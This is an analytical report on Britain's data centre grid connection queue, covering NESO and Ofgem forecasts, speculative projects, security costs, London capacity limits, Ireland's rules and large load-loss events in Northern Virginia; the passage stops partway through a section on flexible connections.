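In its latest ten-year forecast, NESO expects 8.7 GW of data centres to be connected to the grid in 2036. About 2 GW is already connected, so developers would add roughly 6.7 GW in a decade, or 9% of the 75.8 GW in the December 2026 queue. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter issue for building contractors, takes these figures from NESO's data tables. It also quotes NESO's warning, in slides from September, that the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand".

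Other estimates of what Britain will build are several times higher or lower. They differ mostly because some count announced projects, while others use dates in connection contracts, the government's view of what the country needs, or annual energy use.

### The 2 GW connected today

The 2 GW figure has two official sources. The government's draft National Policy Statement for data centres, a planning document, lists "more than 220 data centres and around 2 GW of capacity", and NESO's table gives 2.0 GW for Great Britain in 2025. *What's the problem with data centres?* (Spence, 2026) also gives about 2 GW but links to a separate government estimate for 2024. The House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service, puts UK capacity that year at about 1.6 GW, so Spence may have rounded up.

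Other estimates are higher. NESO's 2025 scenarios had 2.4 GW connected, according to BeBeez's *UK grid operator*, and Oxford Economics' *The UK's data centre boom* gives 2.9 GW. Different definitions probably explain part of this spread. NESO, for example, counts only dedicated data centres, not servers in other commercial buildings.

Britain has little experience of building data centres as large as those in the queue. NESO told Parliament that the average data centre in 2025 was 12 MW and that almost all were connected to the distribution networks. The 173 projects in the transmission queue totalled nearly 59 GW, an average of about 340 MW each.

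### How contracted capacity becomes load

A site's contracted capacity is the most it can draw, and its actual demand stays lower for several reasons. First, developers usually fit out a large data centre hall by hall as customers arrive. Companies told NESO that demand takes seven years on average to build up after connection. Smaller sites can be quicker, and some of the largest may never reach their full capacity.

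National Grid's *Data centre impact study* notes that a site's electricity supply has to run cooling and air-handling equipment as well as computers. The operator must therefore contract for enough capacity to cover a hot afternoon when the servers are busy, whereas Britain's demand peaks on cold evenings, when cooling needs less power. Estimates of "IT capacity", such as Oxford Economics', leave out cooling and air handling, so they are lower than the grid capacity that the same buildings require.

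Finally, a completed hall may be partly empty, and its servers may not be working at full power. After mapping the sector, Alexander (2026) reported in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* that much of today's capacity was unused. Government statistics are consistent with this: data centres drew an average of 0.5 GW in 2024, about a third of the Library's 1.6 GW for that year, or a quarter of 2 GW.

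If the 50 GW of data centres in Ofgem's February paper ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours (TWh). If they used an average of 31% of their capacity, the share implied by NESO's forecast for 2036, they would use about 135 TWh. A yearly average does not show their demand during the winter peak, which would be somewhere between that average and the contracted maximum.

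### NESO's lower forecast of energy use

Every year NESO publishes its Future Energy Scenarios, a set of possible routes to net zero emissions in 2050, along with a ten-year forecast of what it thinks is likely. In the 2025 edition, the scenarios ranged from 3.7 to 6.3 GW of data centres in 2030, and the forecast was 5.2 GW and 20 TWh, the figures NESO later gave to Parliament. For 2050, the scenarios had data centres using 30 to 71 TWh, or 3.4 to 8.1 GW on average. NESO said its ranges were wide because it did not know how many projects would drop out, how fast the others would increase their load, or how much of their capacity they would use.

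NESO's 2026 forecast for data centres' energy use is lower than its previous one. NESO now expects them to use 5.4 TWh in 2026, 14.6 TWh by 2031 and 23.5 TWh by 2036. It had previously expected them to pass 20 TWh in 2030, so its new figure for 2031 is over a quarter lower than its old figure for 2030. NESO had told MPs that its forecast might fall, because operators had given it new information about utilisation and said they might use energy more flexibly. The 2025 forecast implied that sites would use 44% of their capacity on average in 2030, while the 2026 forecast implies 31% in 2036.

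The new forecast also starts from a more realistic level. Its figure of 5.4 TWh for 2026 is consistent with moderate growth from the government's 4.5 TWh for 2024, whereas NESO's 2025 scenarios put current use at 7.6 TWh. NESO still expects faster growth than in the recent past. According to Anthony at GridteamAI, the government's figure for 2020 was 3.2 TWh, so use grew by about 9% a year between 2020 and 2024. NESO's forecast requires about 16% a year for a decade.

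NESO does not publish the probability that any given project will go ahead, and its forecasts could easily be too low. Past growth came from small sites near London, so a few completed projects of 500 MW or more would raise the total considerably. Five average projects from the top size band in Ofgem's July table would add 3.9 GW, more than half of what NESO expects by 2036.

### Estimates for 2030

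Ofgem's December analysis, as quoted by Campbell, says 8.2 GW of the queue is "scheduled to connect by 2030". Adding the 2 GW already connected gives about 10 GW, twice what NESO forecast in 2025 for 2030. The 8.2 GW is based on dates in connection contracts, so it is the capacity that network companies have agreed to provide if both they and the developers finish on time.

Many of those dates may move. Ofgem reported in February that 210 of 340 projects with protected connection dates would have to change their date or connection point (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026, *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*). These projects were the furthest along in the whole queue, which includes power stations, so the proportion for data centres could be different.

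Even if every site connected on schedule, its load would take years to build up. If developers connected the 8.2 GW at an even pace from 2027 to 2030, the average site would have been running for two years by the end of 2030. If each site's demand also rose in a straight line over seven years, the new sites would then draw two sevenths of their eventual load, or at most 2.3 GW in total. Campbell compares the 8.2 GW with twice Scotland's peak demand, which is correct for the sites' capacity but far too high for their likely demand in 2030.

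The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to meet its economic and national security goals, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre growth tests electricity infrastructure* (2026), which cites the Data Centre Covenant, a government policy document of October 2026. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had already forecast in July 2025 that the country would need "at least 6GW" of capacity suitable for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*.

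This is an estimate of need and does not show whether developers will meet it. Computer Weekly looked at the planning status of individual projects and found that total UK capacity, including sites unsuitable for AI, was on course to reach 4.9 GW in 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, a 2025 paper in favour of building more, also said that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW at the current pace of construction. Oxford Economics is more optimistic and expects new data centres to add 6.2 GW of IT capacity by 2030, but its estimate is based on announced projects.

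| Estimate | Year | Capacity (GW) | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthony at GridteamAI, from NESO data | 2025 | 2.0 | Connected sites |
| Computer Weekly | 2030 | 4.9 | Planning status of projects |
| NESO, 2025 forecast | 2030 | 5.2 | Ten-year forecast |
| Government, from Business Quarter | 2030 | 6 | Need for AI capacity only |
| Oxford Economics | 2030 | 9.1 | Current IT capacity plus announced projects |
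| Ofgem, from Campbell | 2030 | about 10 | Connected sites plus contracts due by 2030 |
| Anthony at GridteamAI, from NESO data | 2036 | 8.7 | Ten-year forecast |

It is less clear what the government assumed about data centres in Clean Power 2030, its plan for a power system that runs almost entirely on low-carbon sources by that year. Data Centre Review's comparison in February implied that the plan assumed about 10 GW of data centres. But *UK departments at odds over energy demands of AI datacentres* (Down, 2026) reported that the energy department, DESNZ, appeared to expect AI data centres to use less than a tenth of the technology department's 6 GW, or under 0.6 GW.

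The two reports may be describing different quantities. An average load of 0.6 GW would come to about 5 TWh a year, close to what all of Britain's data centres use now, while 10 GW is more plausible as a capacity figure. If the planners assumed 10 GW of capacity, there would be room for everything scheduled to connect by 2030, but if they allowed only 0.6 GW, three average projects from the queue would use it up.

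### The 153 TWh scenario

In December 2026 journalists at SourceMaterial and Investigate Europe published a much higher figure for energy use. Business Quarter reports that they identified about 140 proposed data centres in Britain that could use an extra 153 TWh a year if developers built all of them. Including existing sites, the total would be 165 TWh, more than half of the electricity the UK consumed in 2025.

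The British figures come from a survey of around 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. According to *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), the journalists and their partners gathered data from commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. Their highest estimates assume that developers build the planned sites at full megawatt capacity, which they consider unlikely. Business Quarter likewise calls the British total a conditional scenario rather than a forecast.

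Dividing 153 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 17.5 GW. The capacity needed to supply this depends on how close to full power the sites run on average. At full power all year, they would need 17.5 GW of capacity, or 125 MW each. At the 44% utilisation in NESO's 2025 forecast, they would need about 40 GW, and at 35% they would need 50 GW, the same as the total capacity of the data centres in Ofgem's February paper.

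That match is most likely a coincidence, as is the fact that both lists contain about 140 sites. The journalists probably did not simply convert NESO's survey into energy. NESO counted developers who held transmission contracts and chose to answer a survey in late 2025, whereas the journalists looked for announced projects in public and commercial records. A developer can announce a site without a grid contract, or hold a contract for a site it has never announced. The lists must still overlap, since many large projects would appear in both.

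The scenario's estimate for existing sites gives a rough check on its method. Planned sites account for 153 of its 165 TWh, which leaves 12 TWh for today's data centres, about 2.7 times the government's figure for 2024. Growth since then, or sites missing from the official statistics, could explain some of the difference, but NESO's estimate for 2026 is only 5.4 TWh. If the researchers overestimated the planned sites by the same factor, the extra demand would be about 57 TWh. That is still more than twice NESO's forecast for all data centres in 2036, mainly because the scenario includes every announced project.

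### Ofgem's £693 billion test

In its July consultation, Ofgem instead estimated the cost of building the whole queue. It multiplied the 73 GW of data centres by £9.5 million per megawatt, an average construction cost it had derived for its proposed fee, and got £693 billion. This is about 23% of the UK's GDP in 2025. For comparison, Ofgem cited a Bloomberg estimate from February that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion worldwide on AI infrastructure in 2026.

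Converted at $1.30 to the pound, the queue would cost about $900 billion, so the four companies would have to spend almost a year and a half of their worldwide budgets in Britain alone. But Bloomberg's estimate now looks too low. Anthony at GridteamAI found that by the third quarter Amazon was expecting to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Meta between $135 billion and $145 billion, a total of at least $355 billion for two of the four companies.

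The main weakness of the test is that it compares a total with annual amounts, although the queue would take more than one year to build. Developers have asked for connections through to 2039, and £693 billion spread evenly over the 13 years from 2027 would be £53 billion a year, or just under 2% of GDP. That would still be an enormous building programme, but it seems much less implausible than spending 23% of GDP in one year. GDP is also a poor guide to what developers can afford, because much of the money would come from abroad and pay for imported equipment.

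The cost per megawatt could be wrong in either direction. The full cost would be much higher if the average leaves out the chips, and lower if developers built less than they had contracted for or if several contracts were for one intended data centre, as in the IET's example of a developer applying in five places. Ofgem also set no threshold for an unaffordable pipeline, so the test cannot be used to estimate how much of the queue is speculative. But it does make it very hard to believe that developers will build the whole queue within a few years.

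Developers told NESO that they had reached a final investment decision on 20 GW of projects. At the same £9.5 million per megawatt, these would cost £190 billion, about 6% of GDP. Jackson (2026), in *Doing the maths on Britain's data centre ambitions*, treated the 20 GW as settled investment, equal to about 40% of peak demand. If that is right, companies had already committed £190 billion to British data centres by the end of 2025.

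Publicly announced investment is far below that. In September 2025 the government announced £31 billion of investment from US technology companies, including $30 billion from Microsoft over four years. Even if the companies spent all of it on data centre construction, it would pay for only about 3.3 GW at Ofgem's average cost. Other investors, British and foreign, would add to this, and some companies may keep their plans private, but together they would have to provide another £159 billion. A gap this large suggests that many of the reported decisions covered only part of a project's cost.

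NESO's forecast passes the same test easily. NESO expects developers to add 6.7 GW by 2036, which would cost about £64 billion, or roughly £6 billion a year.

### How many projects might drop out

The best evidence on attrition would be a completion rate, the share of capacity with a connection contract that developers eventually build. NESO told MPs that attrition was a major source of uncertainty but gave no rate for data centres, and Britain has no earlier group of sites this large from which to calculate one.

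Connections reform is a much weaker guide to what will be built. Anthony at GridteamAI reports that Britain's whole connection queue, including power stations and batteries, shrank from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, and that most of the capacity without a fixed date belonged to developers who had opted out of a firm offer. The 60% reduction shows how much of a queue can disappear when developers have to choose. But the remaining 283 GW has only passed tests on paper, and some of it will fail later. Taking 60% off the data centre total would also be wrong, because most of the projects in NESO's survey had already passed the readiness tests.

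High electricity prices could cause more developers to give up. Very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in the second half of 2025, against a median of 10.47p across 14 European countries. Anthony at GridteamAI considers this the best single explanation for why so little of the capacity in the queue has been built yet. Electricity for a site drawing 100 MW all year would cost about £191 million at the UK price and £92 million at the median. The difference of nearly £100 million a year is a good reason to build elsewhere if the customer does not mind where the computers are.

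However, price cannot explain why projects in the queue are unbuilt, since they are all still waiting for a connection, and developers kept signing contracts while prices were high. Price is a better reason to expect withdrawals later, when developers have connection dates and must find customers willing to pay British prices. Most developers in the NESO survey had not yet found such customers.

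## Evidence on why developers hold places in the queue

Most data centre developers who answered NESO's survey had no customer, yet had kept their places in the queue. In its July 2026 consultation, Ofgem argues that a place costs little to hold and may later be worth a great deal. Much of the industry agrees, but Ofgem has published little data on how many developers hold places for this reason. Some of its own figures also suggest that places are not cheap at present.

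### Why a place is valuable

Companies that run AI services want electricity soon. Ofgem assumes in its modelling that a data centre takes two years to build. A grid connection can take much longer, so the wait for power often determines when a site can open. Land therefore becomes significantly more valuable once it has both planning permission and a connection. Ofgem does not estimate the increase, and says it cannot determine the market value of scarce network capacity.

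A connection contract gives a developer the right to draw power without requiring it to build anything. *The New Race for Power*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, compares a place in the queue to a free call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. The option's owner uses it if the price rises and otherwise lets it lapse.

Developers can also gain from holding several places when they need only one. Planning decisions and connection dates are uncertain, so a company may apply in five locations for a single data centre, as in the IET's example. If each site had an independent 30% chance of getting everything it needed, applying in five locations instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 30% to 83%.

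A developer that does not want to build has a different reason to hold several places. Ofgem points out that such a developer may need to sell only one site, or a few, to make a sufficient return. If it spends £1 million on each of ten sites and sells one for £15 million more than it paid for the land, it makes £5 million even after abandoning the other nine.

Ofgem thinks this behaviour reinforces itself, because extra applications make grid capacity scarcer, which raises the value of land that already has a connection and gives developers more reason to apply. But all of this depends on places in the queue being cheap. If a developer had to risk tens of millions of pounds on each of the ten sites, selling one would not cover the losses on the others.

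### Five types of developer

Ofgem finds broadly five types of data centre developer in the queue, and they want connections for different reasons.

| Type | Business | What a connection offers |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | The largest technology companies, which run cloud and AI services | Power for their own computers |
| Co-location providers | Run data centres and lease the capacity to others | Capacity to lease, sometimes before they have a customer |
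| Energy and infrastructure developers | Combine land, power and a data centre in one project | A project to develop jointly with a hyperscaler or co-location provider |
| Powered land developers | Secure land, planning permission and connections | A ready-to-build site to sell |
| Independent landowners | Own land or hold rights over it, and often work with advisers | A more attractive site for investors or developers |

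Ofgem uses the term "powered land banking" for collecting connected sites in the hope of selling them. It suspects that this is most common among landowners, powered land developers, and energy and infrastructure developers. Hyperscalers and co-location providers have less reason to do it, because their main business is running data centres. But Ofgem has not published how much of the 73 GW each group holds, so land banking could account for a small part of the queue or most of it.

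Ofgem's definition of a speculative project makes this harder to judge. It includes projects whose developer does not appear to have a credible intention and ability to take them to energisation, when the site can first draw power. A powered land developer usually has no such intention, because its business is to sell to someone who does. Read literally, the definition covers these projects, including those that a hyperscaler later buys and builds. Ofgem notes that hyperscalers acquire some of their sites this way.

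Frontier Economics' *Datacentre connections* (2026) defends developers that prepare sites for other companies. It accepts that they can hold valuable places in the queue with relatively little at risk, and that some have little prospect of finding a customer. But it argues that a developer that assembles land, works through the planning system and finds a workable connection is useful, because it takes on risk early and produces a site that a hyperscaler can use.

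Frontier Economics also cites a report by the property company CBRE that hyperscalers secure space around 24 to 36 months in advance. According to figures Campbell quotes, 89% of the December 2026 queue is at least three years from connecting, so even a serious developer might not expect to have signed a hyperscaler yet. The shortage of customers in NESO's survey is therefore weaker evidence of speculation than it first appears.

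### The missing test of need

The connections reform, TMO4+, tests generation and storage projects for readiness and for need under the Clean Power 2030 plan. According to the UK Government, the plan sets out how much of each technology the country needs in 2030 and 2035, divided among 11 transmission zones and 8 distribution zones. A battery project that is ready to build can therefore lose priority because its zone has enough batteries. The tests took priority away from more than 300 GW of surplus generation and storage.

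The reform did not restrict data centres and other demand projects according to need. Ofgem said in February that this was because of the country's ambitions for economic growth and decarbonisation, but conceded that it had "unintentionally led to what appears to be excessive growth" in the queue.

The missing test explains why nothing stopped the growth, but not why it began. Offers can take three months, so developers must have applied for most of the contracts signed by June 2025 before Ofgem approved the reform that April. They may have anticipated the new rules, but companies were also competing for AI sites worldwide, and Ofgem says other countries have similar queues.

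The UK Government treats the queue's rapid growth, 460% in six months on the transmission network, as a sign of speculation. This is weak evidence by itself, because genuine interest in AI was also growing quickly.

Battery conversions are better evidence that developers respond to incentives. Ofgem found that projects totalling at least 9 GW switched from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025, equal to about 15% of the data centre capacity in the transmission queue. A large battery draws power to charge, so its developer may already have land and a contract for a connection that could supply a data centre.

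Britain also has more battery projects than it needs. Green (2026), in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog*, reported in September that Ofgem was minded to approve an extra financial commitment for battery energy storage systems (BESS) to reduce the oversupply. A battery developer that fails the test of need can propose a data centre instead, which does not have to pass such a test.

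Conversions are not necessarily speculative, since a site with a strong connection may simply earn more as a data centre. Converting is also risky, because Ofgem says a project may lose its place in the queue if it changes technology. The period Ofgem examined began 11 months before it approved the TMO4+ reform, so the reform cannot explain all of the conversions. However, some stakeholders told Ofgem that financial incentives and the reform made further conversions increasingly likely when applications reopen.

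### What Ofgem's evidence consists of

Ofgem relies mainly on the project records behind its July count, which it compared with Companies House, the public register of British companies. The register can help show, for example, whether a developer is a new company with few assets. Ofgem lists this comparison among its sources but reports no results from it.

Ofgem also met companies individually, attended industry events and set up an advisory group that included several types of data centre developer. It did not hold formal interviews and publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers described land banking, or whether they were talking about themselves or their rivals.

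Ofgem wrote in its *Summary of call for input responses* (2026) that many demand projects, particularly data centres, were "unlikely to progress". It has not published a count of these projects, and in July it concluded only that its evidence suggested "a material volume" of non-viable and speculative projects.

The lack of a central register is part of the difficulty. Ofgem said, in a statement quoted in The Stack's *300+ data centres jostle for new UK grid connections*, that it was having to "reverse engineer" the data it received to work out what kind of data centre each project was and how speculative it might be. A spokesperson also confirmed to The Stack that the 80 GW figure in Ofgem's July press release was a mistake.

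People in the industry broadly support the diagnosis. The technology trade association techUK called the queue "significantly inflated" in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026). Adhum Carter Wolde-Luhl of Prism Power Group, which supplies electrical equipment for data centre projects, told The Stack that "nobody in this industry believes all of that is real". The company can see which developers are ordering equipment and which are only waiting in the queue.

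This testimony is useful because techUK's members include data centre companies, which might have been expected to defend the queue. However, established operators would benefit if weaker rivals lost their places.

### What it costs to hold a place

Ofgem says entering the queue costs very little, because applicants have traditionally paid only for studies and administration. It also says keeping a place is relatively inexpensive, but this is hard to reconcile with its figures for securities, the financial guarantees that cover a network company's costs if a project withdraws.

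Under the present rules for demand projects, known as Final Sums, a developer generally has to provide security for the full cost of its connection when it accepts an offer or shortly afterwards. Power stations and batteries follow a different method, under which the security falls as a project reaches its milestones. That method also involves a closer check on whether other customers could share the new equipment, which can reduce the security required. A proposed rule change, CMP417, would move demand projects to the same method.

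Ofgem estimated the securities for 19 data centre projects under both sets of rules, as a percentage of each project's construction cost. The table also converts these percentages into pounds for a 100 MW site, using Ofgem's average construction cost of £9.5 million per megawatt.

| Securities | Lowest | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present rules, share of construction cost | 0.9% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 46% |
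| Present rules, 100 MW site | £9m | £75m | £106m | £437m |
| CMP417, initial share of construction cost | 0.06% | not given | 0.2% | 0.41% |
| CMP417, initial amount for a 100 MW site | £0.6m | not given | £1.9m | £3.9m |

The average security under the present rules is about 56 times the initial average under CMP417. Even the median is slightly above 7.5% of construction cost, the maximum commitment fee Ofgem proposes. It is puzzling that so many developers joined the queue if they already have to guarantee this much.

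One explanation is that a security is a guarantee rather than a payment. Developers can deposit cash or use a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if they do not. If a bank charged 2% a year, a £75 million letter of credit would cost £1.5 million a year. A developer that withdraws before much work has begun should also lose less than the full amount, because securities cover costs that network companies incur.

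This makes a place fairly cheap for a company with a rich parent, but small land developers may struggle to get a guarantee at all. The law firm Slaughter and May raises the same problem with the proposed fee, which developers could secure in the same ways. Its *Pay to Stay* (2026) says that single-project companies without strong financial backing could face significant difficulty.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. It covers 19 of the 173 data centre projects in the transmission queue, and Ofgem does not explain how it chose them. It kept the number small because some inputs had to be calculated separately for each project. One project at 46% raises the average considerably, and the other 18 average about 9.3%. The developer with the lowest security would have to guarantee only 0.9%, probably because its site needs little new equipment. Land bankers would have good reason to look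 for similar sites.

The transmission queue's 59 GW of data centres would cost about £560 billion to build, so if the sample's average applied to the whole queue, developers would need securities of about £63 billion. That is implausibly high, at twice the £31 billion of investment from US technology companies that the government announced in September 2025. Either the sample overstates typical securities or many developers have not yet had to provide them in full. Ofgem could test its claim much better by publishing how much security developers have provided.

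Ofgem replies that future securities would be too weak to stop developers from holding places for years. Its assessment assumed that CMP417, or something similar, would go ahead and lower them. The panel that oversees the relevant industry code unanimously recommended CMP417 in July, and Slaughter and May reports that Ofgem is widely expected to approve it. Ofgem sees merit in the change because it thinks the present rules can demand too much security.

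So places may soon become very cheap, partly because of Ofgem's decision. But this does not explain why developers filled the queue in 2025, when the stricter rules still applied. Ofgem's account can explain that period only if guarantees were easy to obtain, or if many developers had not yet provided them.

### The harm to other projects

NESO and the network companies use the queue to help decide where to build lines and substations. Ofgem worries that speculative projects mislead them about future demand, and that large projects increasingly require costly work on the wider network. It also says that planners know much of the queue will never connect, yet spend scarce time studying projects they doubt.

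If planners discount the queue, as NESO does in its forecasts, they are unlikely to build for all of it. The securities also give consumers some protection from the cost of abandoned connections. The harm may therefore come more from wasted planning and delay than from unused power lines.

The UK Government expects the reform of generation and storage to save billpayers up to £5 billion by avoiding unnecessary work on the grid. Ofgem gives no equivalent estimate for data centres and says that valuing the harm speculative projects cause is not feasible.

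Speculative projects also tie up capacity, because network companies have to plan for all projects in queue order. A factory behind several speculative data centres might have to wait for a new substation that it would not need if they left. Other data centres can be delayed too. In February, Ofgem said non-viable projects were potentially blocking some projects needed for AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for large AI sites.

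Projects face delays of up to eight years, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, and Greenberg Traurig refers to waits of seven or eight years. Neither estimates how much of the delay is due to speculation. The UK Government attributes the delays partly to decades of underinvestment in the network and says the recent surge in demand has made them worse. If so, removing every speculative project would shorten the waits but not end them.

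The shortage also varies by location and size. Rob Garbutt, managing director of the co-location provider Asanti, told The Stack that the largest projects might face waits of 7 to 10 years, while smaller regional data centres had capacity available immediately. Asanti has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, because a customer needing only a few racks of servers can rent space in an existing building.

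Ofgem cites the wider connections reform as evidence that clearing a queue helps the projects left in it. The reform has brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. Ofgem does not specify what kinds of project these were, but it expects a "similar impact on demand connections", which suggests that most were power stations and batteries.

Six years is a very large gain for those projects, but they total only 7.8 GW, compared with the 300 GW or more of generation and storage that lost priority. About 1 GW moved forward for every 38 GW that lost priority. At the same ratio, removing 50 GW of data centres would bring forward only about 1.3 GW of other projects. This comparison is crude because the reform may also have prevented delays to projects that kept their original dates. The benefit also depends heavily on location, since a withdrawal in Scotland does not free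 up capacity at a substation near London.

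## Operating experience and trials with large data centre loads

Data centres can use up local grid capacity long before they add much to national demand. Parts of the network in three West London boroughs, Hillingdon, Hounslow and Ealing, have reached full capacity since 2022, which temporarily halted new housing, according to the London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025). The data centres now operating in those boroughs have a combined capacity of about 283 MW, not much more than the average project in Ofgem's July list. Data centres were only part of the cause, because other demand was growing too.

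### Local limits in London

The 283 MW figure comes from Buro Happold's *London's Data Centre Future Growth Forecasts and Strategic Insights* (2025), which the engineering consultancy wrote for the Greater London Authority. Its cover is dated December 2025, but New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026) gives its release date as 27 July 2026. Buro Happold counts 99 operating sites in London with about 1 GW of capacity, and more than 8 GW of requests for future capacity. A new data centre there may wait 7 to 13 years for a connection, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets.

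The new sites are also much larger. UK Power Networks, which runs the distribution network in much of London and the surrounding regions, had about 95 data centres connected in March 2025, averaging roughly 10 megavolt-amperes each (for a data centre, a megavolt-ampere is close to a megawatt). The 40 projects in its pipeline average 109 megavolt-amperes. Their developers tend to ask for full capacity from the first day, which often requires reinforcing both the distribution network and the transmission network above it.

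Operating data centres use a median of around 27–36% of the capacity they have contracted for, according to Buro Happold, which used UK Power Networks' data. If a site has contracted for 30 MW and uses 10 MW, the network company can't safely promise the other 20 MW to anyone else. Part of the shortage in London is therefore capacity that is reserved but unused, although the company would have to supply it if operators filled their remaining data halls.

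The Mayor of London has said that the 99 sites take around 760 MW at peak demand. That would be three quarters of their capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a median of about a third unless the largest sites use a much larger share of their capacity than the rest. The figure may be a capacity instead, because UK Power Networks' central London network has 495 megavolt-amperes of data centres, and adding the 283 MW in the west gives 778.

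National Grid plans to relieve the grid in the west with a new substation at Uxbridge Moor, which would deliver about 1.8 GW, enough for more than a dozen new data centres. A new overhead line into the Slough area is not due until 2036 or 2037. In the meantime, some developers are looking for connections to substations far from their sites, and network companies have brought forward several West London projects by offering connections whose capacity grows in stages or is limited at busy times.

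### Ireland's experience

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in Ireland than in Britain. They used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, compared with 28% for households, according to the CSO, the national statistics office.

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
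| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Electricity consumption by other customers in Ireland rose by 8% in ten years, so data centres account for about 77% of the growth. Ireland's data centres used 7.0 TWh in 2024. DESNZ estimates that data centres in Great Britain, which has more than ten times the population, took 4.5 TWh from the grid that year. NESO forecasts that Britain's data centres will use 23.5 TWh in 2036, less than a tenth of the electricity the UK uses now.

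The Irish regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), tightened its rules in November 2021, telling the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry describes this as a de facto moratorium, though the CRU did not call it one.

Consumption nearly doubled anyway, from 4.0 TWh in 2021 to 7.7 TWh in 2025, probably because sites with older contracts kept using more of the capacity they were entitled to. In Britain, a rule that applied only to new applicants would not affect the existing queue, which accounts for most of the concern there.

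In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with conditions that a developer can plan around:

- A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it has asked to draw, and this plant must take part in the wholesale market.
- Renewable projects in the Republic must supply at least 80% of its annual demand. They must be additional, so a wind farm that already has state support doesn't count, and the developer has six years to get them running.
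- The grid companies must consider whether the particular location is constrained, where previously they had judged whole regions.

DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists these as criteria for sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, so they would apply to nearly every site in the British queue. Britain has no equivalent of the first condition, which requires a developer to provide roughly as much dependable capacity as its site draws. British developers rely on other companies to build the power stations.

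The CRU cites a forecast by the grid operator EirGrid that data centres will account for 31% of Irish electricity demand by 2034, based on contracts already signed. The forecast starts from 9.4 TWh in 2025, but the CSO's figure for that year was 18% lower. Although EirGrid and the CSO may define data centres differently, forecasts based on contracts seem to be too high in Ireland as well.

### When data centres drop off the grid

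A grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal from second to second, so a large load is a problem when it suddenly disconnects as well as when it connects. Sudden disconnections have happened several times in Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres.

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first well-documented case. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the power grid.) At about 7pm on 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried several times to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused another short circuit, making six in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection worked as intended, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time. About 1,500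 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid as a result.

The data centres had switched themselves to backup power; no utility had disconnected them. A data centre has batteries or flywheels that take over at once when the voltage dips, and in many designs the load returns to the grid moments later. Some sites also have a control that counts the dips and, if it registers three within about a minute, moves the whole site to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. Around 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. The settings were sensible for each building, but so many buildings had similar settings that they switched over together.

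With less power flowing, voltage on the network rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. Frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz. NERC did not consider either change dangerous, but warned that larger losses of load could be dangerous.

A larger disconnection occurred at 7:56am on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service. About 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected, according to PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States. The first 2,970 MW disconnected in response to the fault. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (PJM's page does not explain why these figures add up to more than 3,800 MW.) Operators cut generation and rebalanced the system within nine minutes, against a limit of 30. It was the largest event of its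 kind in PJM's history, about two and a half times the size of the events in July 2024 and February 2025.

PJM lost just under 4% of its load. The same 3.8 GW loss in Britain would be over 8% of a 45 GW winter peak, and a larger share of demand on a summer night. PJM also shares its frequency with most of eastern North America, which reduces the effect of a sudden loss. Britain's cables to its neighbours carry direct current, so its grid has to hold its own frequency. Britain doesn't yet have 3.8 GW of data centres. But Uxbridge Moor alone is meant to supply 1.8 GW, more than the load lost in 2024, so a handful of large projects in one place could create this risk.

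American regulators have been slow to turn this experience into rules. NERC set up a task force in August 2024 and issued its highest level of alert on 4 May 2026. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include collecting data on how each site's backup systems behave, testing sites before they open, installing fault recorders, and ensuring that an ordinary, correctly cleared fault does not cause data centres to drop off the grid. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

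On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. The first set is due by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect the most important requirement here, that data centres stay connected through a brief dip, until 2027. PJM notes that wind and solar farms had the same problem, and that it and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Much of the remedy involved settings, which is mildly encouraging.

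### How a flexible connection works

Network companies normally plan for a firm connection, meaning the grid can deliver a site's full contracted power even in the worst hour they plan for. Suppose a developer wants 100 MW from a substation that has 100 MW spare for most of the year but only 60 MW on a cold winter evening. To get a firm connection, the developer has to wait until the company builds more equipment.

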